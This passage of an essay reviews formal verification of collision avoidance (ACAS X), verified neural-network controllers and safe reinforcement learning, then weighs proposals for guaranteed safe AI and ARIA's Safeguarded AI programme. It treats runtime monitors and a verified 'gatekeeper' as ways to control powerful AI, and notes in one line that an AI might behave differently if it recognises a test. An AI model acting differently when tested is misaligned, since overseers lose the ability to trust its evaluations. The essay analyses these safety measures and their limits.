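Jeannin and colleagues checked version 13 of the table at all 648,591,384,375 points on its grid. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice was outside its safe region but other advice would have been safe. With a pilot delay of three seconds, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples. At the other 97.7%, either the advice was safe or no available advice would have been.

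These percentages are not accident rates, because the grid is finer in dangerous situations and the count does not reflect how often each situation occurs in flight. They also depend on which points are checked. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) limited this kind of check to about 196 billion points at which no earlier advice was in force. They still found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those points.

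One of their counterexamples begins with the aircraft 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft/s, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 ft above and descending at 1,500 ft/min, while the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. If nothing changes, the two pass through the same altitude after about ten seconds, when they are still more than 1,900 ft apart. By the time they meet, the climbing aircraft is about 560 ft above the intruder.

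The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once, slowing the climb at g/4, levels off after gaining about 68 ft. In 20 seconds the intruder descends to 100 ft above the pilot's starting height, which leaves about 32 ft between them. Advice to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more would have kept them at least 275 ft apart vertically while they were within 500 ft horizontally.

The ACAS X team had also found this behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it. The example shows that the comparison can find real faults, but not that finding this one required a proof. In a similar case from 2015, inspecting the table after the comparison showed that the table estimated the timing of the encounter badly, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

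Many other counterexamples are less serious, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. When the team ran some of them on the full system, later advice resolved many. The 2016 paper therefore adds larger regions, in which the first advice has to be safe only until new advice can take effect. Across 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, Jeannin and colleagues found between 31.6 million and 898.7 million of these more serious counterexamples. In one of them, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 ft above and descending faster. The table advises the pilot to keep descending, although advice to climb at the start would have worked. By the time the pilot can respond to new advice, it is too late to climb, and even the strongest descent allowed is slower than the intruder's.

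Even these cases are not all dangerous, because the safe regions are conservative and advice outside them may still prevent a collision. The assumption of straight flight can also make sensible advice look wrong. If aircraft that climb fast usually level off soon, advice based on that pattern may be better than advice based on a steady climb.

A point that passes also does not guarantee safety in flight. Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the points they checked. Advice can score best in the middle of a grid cell without scoring best at any corner. They also left out sensor errors and the adjustments ACAS X makes to its scores in flight.

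The team and the developers of ACAS X discussed three ways to build the safe regions into the system. The optimisation could heavily penalise advice outside these regions, a final check could replace such advice as a ModelPlex monitor would, or the system could include the regions among the adjustments it makes in flight. All three keep the decision theory and use proofs to restrict its choices, which fits Platzer's view that the two methods should work together.

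### An intruder that changes course

Real intruders manoeuvre, and their pilots may be trying to avoid the collision too. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots. It uses differential game logic, an extension of dL in which different players make different choices. The earlier proofs cover every permitted response by the pilot, while the new ones show that the pilot has a winning strategy, a way to fly that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within certain limits.

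Suppose the intruder can accelerate up or down at a rate of up to c, and the safe region for the advice assumes that the pilot accelerates at a. The pilot's winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c until the aircraft is climbing fast enough relative to the intruder, and then at c so that the intruder cannot catch up. Whatever the intruder does, the pilot's acceleration relative to it is at least a during the first phase, so the original safe region still holds. With a = g/4 and c = g/8, the pilot needs 3g/8. If the pilot can manage only g/4, the safe region has to assume a = g/8, and the advice is safe from fewer positions.

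One model lets the intruder change its acceleration any number of times but commits the pilot to one choice, because ACAS X does not track the intruder's acceleration. Another model lets the intruder vary its closing speed but not turn round. The most elaborate model combines vertical manoeuvres with follow-up advice, but horizontal manoeuvres are left to future work. KeYmaera X takes between 18 seconds and half an hour to check each of the seven proofs.

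These proofs show that a good strategy exists, but not that a pilot under stress would follow it. Cleaveland and colleagues did not compare the new results with the ACAS X table.

### Neural networks in place of the table

The table takes up a lot of memory, so Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, among others, trained neural networks to approximate it. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) developed a way to check such networks before use. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from the existing dL proof about safe regions and uses ModelPlex to derive the conditions that safe advice must meet. It then requires a proof that the network's output meets those conditions for every input from which the dL model guarantees safety, instead of monitoring them in flight. If the proof succeeds, the guarantee also holds for the network,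 in encounters of any length.

Most tools for analysing neural networks can handle only linear conditions, but the safe regions have curved boundaries. A second method, Mosaic, approximates the curves with straight lines, divides the problem into pieces and passes these to an existing tool. If the tool reports a failure, an exact calculation shows whether it is real or a product of the approximation. By dividing the problem this way, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries for the aircraft networks, whereas simply rewriting the conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion.

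Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight collision-avoidance networks, one for each piece of advice that might already be in force, assuming the intruder was in level flight. The two networks for pilots already told "do not climb" or "do not descend" were safe, and the proofs took 21 and 17 minutes. The other six were unsafe. For each, the program found the first counterexample within 2 to 83 minutes and mapped all the unsafe areas in 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one case, the pilot is following advice to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more when the network reverses it to a descent at the same rate, and a near collision occurs six seconds later.

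The two positive results do not cover moments when the network gives no advice, and a partial check with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks. But within these limits the analysis covers every possible input, whereas the earlier comparison covered only the points on a grid.

The researchers also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

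The largest networks Teuber and colleagues verified have 270 artificial neurons. Some other tools can analyse networks with hundreds of thousands, but only for tiny parts of the input range. They say, however, that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of network controllers that are safe over unlimited time.

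## What the interview implies for trustworthy AI

Engineers can use equations to describe how the trains, robots and aircraft in Platzer's work move, and they can say in one line what must never happen, such as a train passing the end of its track. Both are much harder for an AI system that writes software, gives medical advice or plans experiments, because its effects depend largely on what people do with its output. Anyone who takes the interview as evidence that proofs could make advanced AI safe is therefore also assuming that somebody can model the AI's effects on the world and define harm precisely enough for a proof.

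### MIRI's own view of proof

MIRI did not believe that proofs could guarantee safety. In October 2013, four months before the interview, Muehlhauser explained why in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, using examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to break his encryption system could also factor very large numbers, and systems of this kind became known as "provably secure". But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Rabin's proof also didn't cover every kind of attack, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick its user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Other proofs are wrong. In 2009 researchers broke a digital signature scheme that its designers had "proved" secure two years earlier, in a four-page proof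 with an error nobody had noticed.

Muehlhauser expected the same doubts to remain about a "friendly" AI, MIRI's term for a highly capable AI that is good for humanity. The proof might contain a mistake, and the formal definition of friendliness might leave out something people care about. He thought this definition would be harder to write than a security requirement because it involves philosophy, at which humans are "notoriously bad". Proofs would still give people more confidence than they could have without them. MIRI's message was that an AI with a proof might work and one without "definitely won't work", though he gave no argument for the second claim.

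He also didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AI. He suggested that early systems might have several layers, with only the top control layer built to allow proofs. Platzer's robots use a similar design, in which a small verified check can block commands from a complicated controller. But a check on steering commands needs a far simpler specification than a layer that governs everything an agent plans.

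MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because readers often misunderstood it. Critics had accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, of promising such an AI, and Muehlhauser wrote in a post that he could find no example of Yudkowsky using those words. A reader then sent him several passages, which he added to the post in October 2014. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. He had also written that the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI was to build a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic".

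Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. But a catastrophe happens in the physical world, so the critics had some grounds for their reading. In a clearer passage from 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that a proof is never certain, because its axioms might contradict each other, but that if they don't, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. This matters for an AI that rewrites itself many times, because even a small risk of error in each rewrite would add up.

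### A learner that may only take proved actions

Platzer's work moved closer to AI after the interview. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, describes a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, for "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". Verifying ACAS X had taken a lot of work, and the project aimed to reduce this work for other machines that use AI. The first year's work was mainly on KeYmaera X, which was released as open-source software and gained a way to record proofs so that others can check them independently.

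The grant also supported research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Such a program can find good strategies without an accurate model of its surroundings, but it may do dangerous things while it learns. In 2018 Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used a proved model to limit what the learner may try. Before each action, the program applies two ModelPlex monitors:

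1. The model monitor checks whether the machine's last movement fits the model's physics.
2. If it does, the controller monitor rules out every action that the verified controller would not allow, and the learner chooses from the rest.
3. If it doesn't, the learner may choose any action.

All limits are removed when something has gone wrong because the actions an inaccurate model permits may not be the safe ones.

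Fulton and Platzer proved that the machine stays safe throughout its training, whatever the learning algorithm, as long as the world behaves as the model describes. This holds because every permitted action preserves the loop invariant from the original safety proof. The result also assumes that the learner can fully observe the machine's state.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they tried the learned strategy from 12,848 starting situations in which the car could still avoid a crash:

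| Outcome | With proved limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The limits prevented every crash, as the theorem implies they should, but the car lost the one ahead in 96% of the situations. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to fewer such failures than ordinary learning, but by their figures it led to more. Their car followed steadily more often than the ordinary learner, though in under 4% of cases. The ordinary learner still crashed in 82% of cases and had hardly learned the task, so the comparison is weak evidence that proofs make learning more efficient.

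In another test, the simulation sometimes moved the cars two units closer together, which the model did not allow for, so the safety guarantee no longer held. The car still remained mostly safe in this simple setting. When the simulation did this 5% of the time, the car crashed from only a handful of starting situations. At 50%, it crashed from 41, or from 34 if the program rewarded the learner for returning to conditions the model covered.

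One accurate model is rarely enough in varied surroundings. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton, 2019) introduced ways to update a model while preserving its proof. Platzer described a similar aim to the Future of Life Institute in 2018. A self-driving car can't determine whether the driver ahead is looking for a parking space or about to change lanes, so he wanted it to carry several models and comply with those that best explain its observations.

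### One condition for the network and the machine

Engineers can also prove that an already trained network is safe. Teuber and colleagues did this for aircraft, but they had to join the proof about the network to the proof about the aircraft by hand. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, August 2026) presents a way to connect the two by computer.

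Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step, a neural network takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change to the car's sideways velocity. The proof that the car never leaves the road needs only one fact about the network. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, its output must be within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one. For instance, if the readings go from 0.5 to 1, the output must be between −2.75 and −0.25, which pushes the car back toward the middle.

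Any network that meets this condition, whatever the network's size or training, keeps the car on the road indefinitely. A specialised tool checks that the network meets the condition, and a general-purpose prover checks that this is enough to keep the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues write the condition once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both programs. They proved the car safe in four provers. In one of these, they also verified a medical device controlled by a neural network, using a model with continuous change. Vehicle removes the risk of miscopying the condition from one tool to another, but a person still has to find a suitable condition and model the wind.

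### Can language models write the physics?

Writing such models is slow work for specialists. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, including Platzer, tested whether language models could do it. They gave the language models 20 hard undergraduate problems about moving objects and asked for formal models in differential game logic. If KeYmaera X could not read a formal model, the language model had up to three chances to repair it. A checker then calculated what the formal model implied and compared this with the known solution.

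With solved examples in the prompt and the best of five attempts counted, OpenAI's o3 solved 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 45% and GPT-4o 20%. None of the models solved the remaining six problems, though the best attempt at each may have been correct but too complex for the checker.

One problem shows how easily a model can go wrong. A point covers half of a distance at speed v₀, then spends half of the remaining time at v₁ and the other half at v₂. The task is to find its average speed. A plausible-looking model allowed each stage to last zero time, so the point could stay still and any average speed counted as correct. Even after a repair, the textbook solution failed the check because it holds only if the distance is not zero and the speeds are suitably positive, which the textbook had not stated.

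The checker caught both faults because it had the solution to compare with. No such solution exists for a new robot in a hospital corridor, so engineers would have to test the model against measurements, and they could not simply count the best of five attempts. The scores also come from 2025 systems, and current language models are considerably stronger. Kabra and colleagues suggest that robots might eventually write models of unfamiliar situations as they encounter them. This would answer Levitt's complaint that nobody can model an open environment in advance, but the robot would rely on a model that no person had reviewed.

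### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending model-based proof to AI in general. Every system that could do serious harm would need a quantitative safety guarantee, with three components behind it:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
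- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

A dL safety claim [α]P fits this pattern, with α as the world model, P as the specification and KeYmaera X as the verifier. The proposal also allows guarantees that set an upper limit on the probability of harm, and world models built with machine learning. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

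Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot support such guarantees, because testers may miss a serious fault and an AI might behave differently if it recognises a test. They also want monitors to compare the world model with reality during operation, with a backup system ready to take over, much as in ModelPlex.

Their examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. In one, an AI screens requests for synthetic DNA and accepts a sequence only if it can verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The world model for this would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease.

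### People, biology and harm

Even sympathetic researchers have doubts about such plans. Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues had thanked for his contributions to their paper, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

The most serious objection is that nobody has an adequate model of people or biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it could do in a human body, and no existing model comes close to that. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

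They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee can be weak. With an error rate of one in 100,000 and one step per second, that lower bound falls to about 37% after 28 hours. Errors in the model can therefore accumulate in the way Yudkowsky wanted proofs to prevent.

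Another reply is that the model can treat people nondeterministically, by allowing a range of behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. This can work for Platzer's ground robots, because people's top speed is enough to calculate a safe distance without a theory of why they walk where they do. But it is hard to think of an equivalent limit for someone reading a chatbot's advice. If the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, hardly any useful answer is provably harmless, and any narrower range needs evidence about how people behave.

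Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This may be true, but an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give people a model they can read and check. They expect that a model of human behaviour may have to balance accuracy against ease of understanding. Their most general reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write models, but it doesn't make a particular model accurate enough for a guarantee.

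The specification raises a separate problem, because there is no accepted formula for harm. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice does harm may depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A measurable substitute for harm can also fail once a powerful AI optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing attempts to define harm in terms of cause and effect, and hope that AI will help people find and criticise specifications. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do.

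Their more convincing reply is that many useful specifications are narrow. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens requires only a precise description of those pathogens, not a theory of disease. However, the proof covers nothing outside that description, such as a newly designed virus. A talk called *Provably Safe AI* describes an even clearer case, in which researchers extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that it adds any numbers correctly. The specification was easy because addition has an exact definition. The speaker nonetheless proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds.

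A proof also has to be about the machine that people use. A correct proof about a DNA synthesiser doesn't show whether the device on the bench has the circuits and software that the proof describes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building systems from hardware modules that reveal tampering. This could help, but somebody would still have to inspect the modules or trust their manufacturer.

### What Britain has funded

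Dalrymple brought these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (November 2023), he predicted that people would eventually build comprehensive world models that humans can audit. He conceded that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, but thought such an AI could help produce specifications and certifiable solutions for particular tasks.

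The resulting programme, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It pays for software for writing models, specifications and proofs, and for research on who should decide what the specifications require. It has also funded early work on applications, including a project in which the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

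ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. It had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would train specialised AI to use these tools, but cancelled the competition in late 2025 and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. The programme had also been meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but in the May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on this to be less likely.

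The reorganisation of August 2026, in which ARIA moved the programme into a research area called *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, mattered much less. According to ARIA's note on *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the old area's remit continues in full and no active funding was affected. ARIA is now inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will try to break that software.

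ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons for choosing cybersecurity. The choice also avoids much of the difficulty with models. As Kabra and colleagues point out, a program is already a mathematical object that can be verified, whereas for a robot someone must first model the physical world. Software proofs still depend on assumptions about attackers, as Rabin's did, but the programme's present focus will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model people or biology well enough.

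### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now write proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step. They have used this method to solve some of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

This weakens the old objection that proofs in formal verification take too much expert labour. KeYmaera X suits such help because it has a small trusted core, which Platzer told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 allows "much more liberal automation".

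Formal verification does not ensure that the model is right. Mathematicians usually agree on the statement of a conjecture long before anyone proves it, but no such agreed statement exists for a new robot or an AI adviser. A prover can verify a theorem about fixed obstacles even if the real obstacles move. Ammann expects that as proofs scale up, trust will increasingly depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully.

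Proofs that take little effort to produce could help with that examination. Engineers could use them to test a model against hundreds of ordinary facts, or to check whether a controller stays safe when they weaken each assumption in turn. A person or an AI would still have to think of the assumption that matters, such as the assumption that corners stand still.
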